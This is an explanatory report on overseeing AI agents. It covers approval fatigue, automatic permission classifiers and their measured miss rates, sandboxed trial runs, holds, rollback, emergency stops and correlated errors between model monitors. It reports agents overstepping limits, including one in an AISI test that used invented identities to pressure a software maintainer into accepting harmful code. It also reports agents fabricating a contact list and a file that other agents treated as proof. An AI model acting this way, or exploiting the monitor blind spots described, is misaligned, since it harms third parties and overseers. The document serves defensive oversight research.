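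*Breaks and rotation.* Laboratory research on vigilance supports rest breaks, and aviation rules limit how long flight crews can work. The case for rotation draws partly on research into people supervising several unmanned vehicles. But as in the control rooms Bainbridge described, a reviewer who has just taken over lacks a feel for what the agent has been doing. Rotating reviewers between runs avoids this problem, while rotating them halfway through a 40-step run could leave no reviewer who remembers the choice made at step 6.

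Roles should be separated so that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. If the employee has to clean the database by Friday, a colleague with no deadline is a better judge of whether to allow the deletions, provided the colleague knows enough about customer accounts. The principle is sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of it with agents.

Some of their other proposals are new and untested, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their behavior to the measure. If a company checks how long its reviewers spend on each request, some will learn to wait 30 seconds and then approve it.

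### Do people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that good tools are necessary but won't solve the problem, because explanations can mislead and no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. The experiments with Magentic-UI, in which a better interface left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, support the first point. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the argument that well-aligned agents won't need oversight, because nobody has demonstrated such agents and training on human preferences can't replace attentive people if it depends on approvals given without attention.

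A third objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users have to authorise an agent's actions rather than evaluate documents, as they do with a search engine, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. There is more direct evidence on this objection than on the others.

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting Claude in 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs redirecting. On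 this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

That is a reasonable way to work, and the figures suggest that experienced users don't just stop paying attention. But they don't show that users intervene at the right moments. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Part of the rise in interruptions also happens because someone who approves every action can refuse one, and so has less need to interrupt than someone who doesn't. People whom the agent had let down may have given up before their 750th session. The Decoder described the finding less favorably, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

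Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. A question such as "Is a shared e-mail address enough to treat two accounts as one customer?" would be more useful to the retailer than 600 requests to delete something. It shows the employee a doubtful decision when it arises, but the agent asks only if it treats the choice as doubtful.

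A person can also catch what other safeguards have missed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents had open access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

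Human review succeeded here, but under conditions that differ from those of most approval gates. The maintainer hadn't spent the day approving the agent's requests and had no stake in its task. AISI's staff, who were responsible for the agents, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. They learned of the activity from a general security alert on 28 July, about three days after it began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent. It is now adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

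## Automatic checks, delays and undo

A company with many agents soon runs out of attentive people to answer approval requests. It can cope with the agents' speed in two other ways. Software can check each action almost as fast as the agent acts. The company can also delay an action's effects or make them reversible, so that a person who reviews the action late can still correct a mistake.

### An action's route through auto mode

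An *automatic checker* is a rule, classifier or second model that reviews an agent's actions without waiting for a person. Claude Code has one called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reason for it: users accepted 93% of permission prompts anyway. In auto mode, a proposed action can pass through five stages:

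- *Fixed rules.* Reading and searching files goes ahead at once, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse. Auto mode ignores any permission of the user's own that is broad enough to let arbitrary code through, such as "always allow Python".
- *A fast classifier.* Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, which answers only whether to block. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
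- *A slower look.* If the answer is "block", the same model considers the action again and reasons in writing before it decides.
- *Back to the agent.* A block doesn't end the run. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
- *A person.* After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the run.

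The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they could sway the classifier toward approval, and the results because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked that ID up or invented it.

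In the duplicate-accounts run, the command that deletes 600 accounts would reach the classifier, which could reasonably allow or block it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block an agent from deleting shared branches of code because a user said "clean up old branches", a vague request that led to an irreversible deletion. But an employee who asks an agent to remove duplicate accounts has plainly asked for some deletions.

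Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

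That is still far better than the paid testers did in Anthropic's approval-fatigue experiment, where they caught 13.6% of the planted commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, so the 17% is a better guide to borderline cases. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic is also testing its own product, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

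### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a checker flags 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 8 harmful actions, misses 2, and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. Even if a checker has a low error rate, most of its alarms can be false when harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones.

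| Checker | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Auto mode's measured rates (83% and 0.4%) | 8 | 40 | 17% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, whereas catching every harmful action barely raises it. The figure of 10 harmful actions in 10,000 is an assumption. If harmful actions are rarer, a smaller share of alarms will be real.

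A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each alarm could check 108 of them in under three hours, whereas checking all 10,000 actions at that rate would take 250 hours. But if 13 of every 14 alarms are false, the reviewer may start dismissing them unread. Auto mode largely avoids this by sending the alarm to the agent, which simply tries again if the alarm is false. But the user may never look at the real alarms, because a person takes over only when blocks accumulate. False blocks alone can also stop a long run, since at a false-block rate of 0.4% an agent reaches the limit of 20 in about 5,000 calls.

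### When nobody has given the checker the rule

A checker can apply only the limits it has been given. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task. The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions outside those limits, respectively, and blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. The checkers were not statistically significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

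These miss rates are far above Anthropic's 17%, and much of the gap comes from the tasks. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action was in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. One request, for example, was to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets, but the requirement that the files be the user's own appeared only in the answer key. The rates therefore reflect incomplete instructions at least as much as poor judgement.

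The team then added a sentence to each request, stating whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system. On those 132 actions, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks also became rarer. Switching to a stronger model without adding the sentence didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

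The sentence helped the agents as well as the checkers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with it, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The retailer would probably gain more from writing "merge two accounts only if their customer numbers match" than from paying for a better checker.

### Running the command before judging it

Even with a clear rule, a checker that reads only the command can't tell what the command will do, just as a person asked to approve "setup.py" can't. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a checker called Caper that takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and withholds the output. A second model then receives a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and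 tells the agent why.

The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to predict the effects by reading the files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the twins. The trial run therefore helped mainly by letting the checker approve safe commands with confidence.

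With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in this test still ended in harm. However, Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result may not match the product Anthropic sells. On a second set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, the harm rate fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the next best system from other developers.

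The model's decision typically took 3.2 seconds and the isolated workspace added about half a second, so checking 600 deletions one at a time would take about 37 minutes. If the agent deleted them all with one script, a single trial run on a copy of the retailer's database could show all 600 missing rows at once. The checker, or an employee, could then see that the names in many pairs don't match.

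### Does stepping in change the outcome?

An alarm prevents harm only if someone responds correctly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this by replaying runs from a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name, or a date that appears only in a handwritten note. A program checks the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and e-mails against the correct answer.

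To test a proposed correction, the software restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step and carries out the new action in place of the agent's. The same agent then continues alone, five times over. The software also replays the agent's *original* action from the same point five times, as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is

success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action.

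The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. When the researchers replayed original actions from randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, they would have credited such successes to the correction. In one failed run, seven models proposed correcting an e-mail at step 43. The agent succeeded in all five attempts with the corrected e-mail and in one of five with the original, so the correction scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42. The agent failed all five attempts with the changed refund but succeeded in three of five with the original, so that correction scored −60 points.

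In the first part of the study, 13 models diagnosed 62 failures after the runs had ended. The failed runs came from three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and averaged 66 steps. The study included only failures that the agent repeated when it tried again. Each diagnosing model read the whole run, knew that it had failed, and could change one action.

Scores ranged from +32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the results don't establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 at its highest setting. There were five failures that no model repaired, some of which may have needed more than one change.

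Causal repair is a different standard from the expert labels used in earlier tests of finding the faulty step. It gives full credit to a correction that works, even if it comes at a later step than the original cause. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run had gone wrong, but came only eighth at repairing it.

The second part tested live oversight. Five models supervised 87 recorded runs, the 62 failures and 25 successes, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, with a 5-point penalty for doing so.

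| Supervisor | Causal repair on failing runs | Interventions on successful runs | Net score | Tokens written per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | 1,008 |

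Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so choosing a useful correction at a useful moment was harder than noticing trouble. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed these failures afterwards and 14.5 points less when it supervised the runs live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. Only one of the four models tested in both roles showed a clear gap, but that is enough to make it unsafe to choose a live supervisor based on how well it diagnoses failures afterwards.

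Canale and Soulis chose the 5-point penalty for interrupting rather than measuring it. The measured effect of intervening in successful runs was between 0 and +0.8 points, so the interruptions did no harm on average. But the researchers had selected runs in which the agent also succeeded at least 80% of the time on replay, and such runs may withstand interference better than most.

In the test, 71% of runs failed, which is also much more than a company would hope to see. If the charge stayed the same and good runs were not affected in any other way, Gemini 3.8 Flash would break even when about 1% of runs were heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna, which interrupted more good runs, would need about 5%. These estimates rest on only 25 successful runs in one simulated shop.

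The two best supervisors also wrote the most before deciding. At 100 tokens a second, a check of 5,906 tokens takes about a minute, and the runs averaged 17 such checks. An agent may therefore have to wait for a careful automatic supervisor, much as it does for a person.

### Holds and limits

A *hold* lets the agent finish but postpones the irreversible part. Suppose the retailer changes its database so that deleting an account only closes it, and permanent deletion follows 24 hours later. The employee who needed 270 seconds to respond now has a day instead of two minutes, and can restore all 600 accounts. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS incident, adopted a similar delay of 48 hours.

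A one-day hold is long enough only if someone notices the problem within that day. Suppose 30 of the 600 closures are wrong and each of those customers has a 2% chance of trying to log in on any given day. The chance that at least one of them finds the account closed is 45% in the first day and about 99% within a week. If the retailer relies on complaints alone to discover mistakes, it needs a week's hold. Closing the accounts at once also helps, because customers would have no reason to complain in time if their accounts worked normally until permanent deletion.

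Holds also have drawbacks, because the retailer keeps personal data for longer and customers have to wait for refunds they are owed. It therefore makes sense to hold only the actions that nobody can reverse.

A *rate limit* slows the damage instead. The loss before someone stops the agent is roughly

rate of harmful actions × response time.

If someone takes 270 seconds to respond, the retailer loses all 600 accounts at five deletions a second, or 27 accounts at one deletion every ten seconds. To lose no more than ten, it would have to limit the agent to one deletion every 27 seconds. The job would then take four and a half hours, and someone would have to be available throughout.

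A rate limit doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, as at PocketOS. A *spending limit* caps the total an agent can spend instead of how fast it can act. An agent with a daily budget of €500 can't waste more than that in a day, however fast it works, but it can waste €500 every day until somebody notices.

### What stock markets do

Stock exchanges use similar devices. Under rules adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010, US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal day, but a fall of 20% ends trading for the day whenever it happens. During the crash itself, an automatic rule paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. According to the US regulators' report, prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began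 to recover.

The retailer could stop an agent in the same way, on a simple signal, and investigate afterwards. For example, its database could block further changes if an agent closes more than 1% of all accounts within an hour. This rule doesn't need a model to check whether the closures are right, so it works as fast as the agent does.

However, the comparison fails in several respects. A steep fall in prices is a warning everyone can see, but closing 600 accounts may be exactly what the retailer wanted. An agent that closes five wrong accounts a day would never trigger the rule. An exchange also controls the trading on it, whereas an agent may work through a database, an e-mail service and a bank, none of which tracks activity in the others.

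Halting trading is also safer than stopping an agent halfway through a job, because investors still own the same shares during the halt. Exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards, as they did in 2010 for trades at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones. They can do this because they hold the records and know both parties, whereas nobody has that power over the e-mails an agent sends.

### Rollback

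*Rollback* means returning a system to the state it was in before an action. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building oversight around rollback. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it, so the agent should act first and the user should be able to undo what it did.

Undo can work in two ways. In the first, the software performs a reverse action, such as deleting a message the agent has just posted. A language model may have to work out the reverse action, and it can get this wrong. In the second, the database keeps the changes provisional until the user confirms them. This is more reliable but slower, and other users may have to wait.

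For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read e-mails but not send them. They also ask online services to offer dry runs that show the result of a request without carrying it out. They wrote working code for their design but didn't measure how well it prevented harm.

Of the incidents with known outcomes in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. The paper introduces YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. The agent can reverse its own changes but can't make them permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight and left it in place in three. In one of those three, a script copied a program to a new folder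 and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The original files survived in all 11 tasks, so a user could still have recovered them.

Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on their larger set of 102 dangerous tasks. The agent reversed some changes in 66 of them, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper. It appears that no person reviewed the provisional changes, so the test measured only half of the design. Still, the results suggest that a separate checker spots the agent's mistakes better than the agent does.

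Rollback remains uncommon in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that 27 offered any way to do it.

Restoring the files or the database can also leave the agent with false beliefs. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that the agent's notes are out of date after a restoration. If the retailer restores its database but not the agent's history, the agent may carry on as though the 600 accounts were still gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working history together with its environment, and keeps a separate memory of what went wrong so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

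If an agent's history is restored to a point before it paid a refund, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. It may also regain a one-time permission it has already used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and checks it after every restoration. The log works only if someone has identified which actions are irreversible.

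### Messages and secrets

Rollback can't undo effects outside the system. If the agent e-mails 600 customers that their accounts are closed, the retailer can restore the accounts and send a correction, but some people will have read only the first e-mail, and others may already have opened new accounts.

Disclosure is even harder to repair, because the harm lies in what somebody now knows. On the 682 tasks with varied dangers, YoloFS did no better than having no approval (21.2% of tasks harmed, against 19.7%), which Wu and colleagues attribute to credentials that the agent had already sent out. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. It proposes that each of an agent's tools should come with a standard description of how far its actions are reversible, covering the reverse action, who may perform it, what it costs and how long it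 remains possible.

The remaining option is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. If an agent leaks a password, the retailer can change it, and the leaked copy becomes useless unless someone has already used it. If the agent leaks customers' home addresses, the retailer has nothing equivalent to change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also warns that compensation can fail, for example if a bank rejects the request to return a payment. None of the 2026 recovery systems the paper compares removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services.

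The control therefore has to come before the action. YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, because reading a secret can't be undone. Caper cuts off the network during its trial runs, so an attempted transfer appears in the report but doesn't go through. An e-mail program's "undo send" button works similarly, because the program waits a few seconds before sending a message. The retailer could hold its agent's messages for an hour before sending them.

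### Stopping halfway

An *emergency stop* ends a run at once. It shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation, and it has to stop everything the agent has started. If the employee closes the agent's window while a deletion script is running on the server, the script may continue. A dependable stop also cancels queued work and withdraws the agent's access to the database.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. Suppose the agent merges accounts by deleting the duplicates and then attaching their old orders to the accounts it has kept. If the employee stops it between the two stages, 600 sets of orders are left without an account, and those customers can't return goods or claim on a guarantee. Restarting the agent may cause further errors, because it could repeat work it had already finished. For payments, the usual protection is to give each request a unique number, so that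 the bank ignores a second request with the same number.

Patil and colleagues recommend letting users demand that an operation be *atomic*, meaning that all of it happens or none of it does. The retailer could make each merge of two accounts atomic, so that the database moves the orders and closes the duplicate together. The employee could then stop the agent at any point and find every pair either merged or untouched. This works because one database holds both the orders and the accounts. If a merge also changes a record at a payment company, the retailer can't normally reverse both changes in one operation.

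The right way to stop an agent therefore depends on the job. An agent halfway through a correct merge should finish that pair first, while one sending customer data to a stranger should lose its connection immediately. The employee won't have time to choose between these during the run, so the retailer has to decide beforehand which kind of stop each button performs.

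## Teams of agents and conflicts between oversight designs

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the work, starts other agents and combines what they return. Suppose the retailer's orchestrator gives a third of the customers to each of three matching agents, which list the duplicate accounts. Three merging agents then close the accounts on those lists.

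In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. The retailer could test each of its seven agents separately and still be surprised by what they do together.

### How the three problems feed one another

The retailer now has seven traces, and none of them shows everything that happened. One matcher may list two accounts as *possible* duplicates because they share an e-mail address. A merging agent, instructed to merge whatever is on the list, then closes one of them. Both agents have followed their instructions. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may not find the cause of such a failure. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because several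 reasonable actions caused the harm together.

Variation in one agent's behaviour also affects the input to other agents. If the first matcher uses e-mail addresses, the second uses names and the third uses customer numbers, the merging agents receive three lists that look alike but were matched by different rules. If each matcher independently chooses a sound rule in 90% of runs, all three do so in only 73%. Later agents may not correct the resulting errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few of the earlier errors.

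Parallel work also shortens the intervention window. Three merging agents that each close five accounts a second finish 600 accounts in 40 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for one agent, and the employee has more traces to understand in that time.

Agents that share files can come to treat one agent's mistake as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies was not enough to prevent the error from spreading.

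Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin and replacing free text between agents with *structured handoffs*, which are forms with required fields. In their example, a booking agent guesses the departure airport when it receives a free-text request, but stops and asks when it receives a form with the airport field empty. The retailer's form could require the matching rule and the evidence for each pair. The employee would also have one table to read instead of several conversations, though a matcher could still enter "confirmed" for a pair that only shares an e-mail address.

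Delegation also complicates permissions. A matcher that isn't permitted to close accounts may ask a merging agent to do it, and the merging agent may treat the request as authorised. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, and giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated to it. They also want shutting down an agent to stop every agent below it in the chain, because otherwise the employee could stop the orchestrator while the merging agents keep running.

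### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger team, with about 10,000 agents working at once. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages in that time, or eight to nine a second. A person who glanced at each message for ten seconds would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

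OpenAI's staff steered the project without following it message by message. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups and moved agents to the most promising line of work. They had Codex consolidate each group's most useful insights to share with the other groups. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, which could have changed the team's behaviour.

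Nobody needs to read the messages to check the proof, because GPT-6 Astra helped translate it into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. The translation took another 17 hours. Lean checks only the result, not whether an agent did something harmful while looking for the proof. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to guard against such harm. The retailer lacks even a check on results, because no proof checker can establish that two accounts belong to the same person.

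Smaller teams of agents already take up much of some people's working day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that Anthropic studied its own workforce and found that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions. Even non-technical staff would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

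Anthropic's staff are not typical users. In Anthropic's separate research on Claude Code, only 5% of sessions fell into a category that combines testing code with orchestrating agents and automated pipelines. The categories differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Remedies that get in each other's way

Reid and colleagues recommend recording every handoff and what each agent inferred from the messages it received. These records would help an investigator who already suspects the matching rule, but they would burden an employee who has to check every run with more to read. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend tools that search, group and summarise traces.

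If a model writes the summaries, somebody has to check them too. Comparing a summary with seven full traces takes at least as long as reading the traces, so the employee can realistically check only a sample. Checking a sample shows how often summaries omit something important, but it doesn't correct the summaries that nobody checked.

An approval gate at each handoff could catch a matching agent's assumption before a merging agent acts on it, but every extra request takes more of the reviewers' attention and adds to approval fatigue. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum review load per person. When requests exceed it, the company would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents protects reviewers' attention but makes the agents wait, and at Anthropic agents already spend most of their session time waiting.

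A hold lets the agent keep working, but held actions accumulate. If 20 agents together produce 120 held actions an hour around the clock, a 24-hour hold keeps 2,880 actions pending at a time, and a one-week hold keeps 20,160. If nobody reviews these actions before the hold ends, it only delays any harm they cause.

In a team, other agents may also use a result that is still pending. Suppose a marketing agent reads the customer list during the hold and sends a discount only to the accounts still open. When the retailer restores a wrongly closed account, its owner still hasn't received the discount. If an agent at another company has acted on the list, the retailer needs that company's cooperation to reverse the action.

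Limiting the data that agents share protects privacy but makes coordination and checking harder. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. A merging agent that receives only account numbers can't leak a customer's date of birth, but it also can't detect that two dates of birth differ.

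A similar conflict arises over the language agents use with one another. Compressed messages may let agents coordinate faster, but people can't read them. Rewarding agents for messages that satisfy a monitor is risky for the same reason as training on written reasoning, so Reid and colleagues would keep monitors' scores out of training.

### When two checks fail together

A second model can check the first without taking up anyone's time. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong merges. If their failures are independent, both miss the same merge 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

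share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two checkers that each miss 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second checker catches nothing the first missed. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their written answers. At that correlation, 80 out of 1,000 wrong merges would get past both checkers, compared with 40 if their errors were uncorrelated.

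Models are likely to make the same mistakes because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods and sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so checkers probably won't become independent as models improve. Two checkers may also read the same incomplete trace. If it leaves out the customers' names, neither checker can notice that the names differ.

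Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also tested *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to classify claims as true or false. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between individual checkers can easily outweigh the benefit of mixing families.

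Adding more checkers soon stops helping as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli calculates the number of effectively independent votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

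where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

The same thing happened with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

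All these tests use questions with fixed answers, so they don't measure how often two monitors miss the same harmful action by an agent. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

The retailer could find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues show each checker a claim and its opposite separately. For the retailer, these could be "these accounts belong to one customer" and "these accounts belong to two customers". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the result looks the same as when both are correct.

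A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. A database rule that compares customer numbers can fail, but a persuasive explanation won't change its result. A customer who reports being unable to log in provides evidence that was not in the agent's trace.

### A combined design for the duplicate accounts

The retailer could combine the earlier designs so that the employee mainly approves the matching rule before the run and compares pairs of accounts after it.

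| Part of the design | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule: merge only if customer numbers match | Settles the definition of a duplicate before the run | Accounts without numbers; wrong numbers |
| Tests on a copy with known duplicates and failing lookups | Measure how often the agents go wrong | Conditions nobody tried; rare failures |
| A merge tool that fetches both numbers itself | Refuses merges by e-mail address or name, whichever agent asks | Wrong numbers; duplicates the agents miss |
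| A handoff form with the evidence for each pair | Separates possible duplicates from confirmed ones | False entries |
| A database log that the agents can't edit | Records which agent closed which account | The reasons for each choice |
| Code that flags pairs with different surnames | Sends suspicious pairs to the employee | Relatives with one surname; false alarms after marriages |
| An employee's check of flagged pairs and 50 random ones | Adds human judgement | Many rare errors |
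| A one-week hold on deletions and messages to customers | Keeps closures reversible | Mistakes nobody notices that week; data already disclosed |
| A stop that withdraws every agent's access | Ends the run without the agents' cooperation | Problems nobody notices; changes at outside services |

The hold also lets the retailer drop the cap of 50 merges between reviews, which would interrupt the employee 12 times in a run of 600. Because every closure is reversible for a week, the employee can review one sample at the end instead.

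A single flaw in the data can still get through several parts of the design. Suppose an old import gave both spouses in some married couples the same customer number, so six of the 600 closures are wrong. The written rule and the merge tool both accept these pairs, and the surname check doesn't flag them.

If the employee recognises such pairs on sight, a random sample of 50 has about a 41% chance of revealing the problem. If each affected customer has a 2% chance of trying to log in on any day, the chance that at least one does so within the week is 57%. If the two checks fail independently, together they have about a 75% chance of exposing the problem before permanent deletion. They might not, because the employee may mistake a different first name for a typing error, and the couple may keep using the account that still works.

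### Where no combination is enough

This design works because closing an account is reversible, the job can wait and the retailer can describe the harm it wants to prevent. Other jobs lack at least one of these conditions. An agent that defends a computer network may have to act within seconds. An agent that trades with unknown agents on the open internet may start a chain of events that, as Reid and colleagues point out, no single operator can stop.

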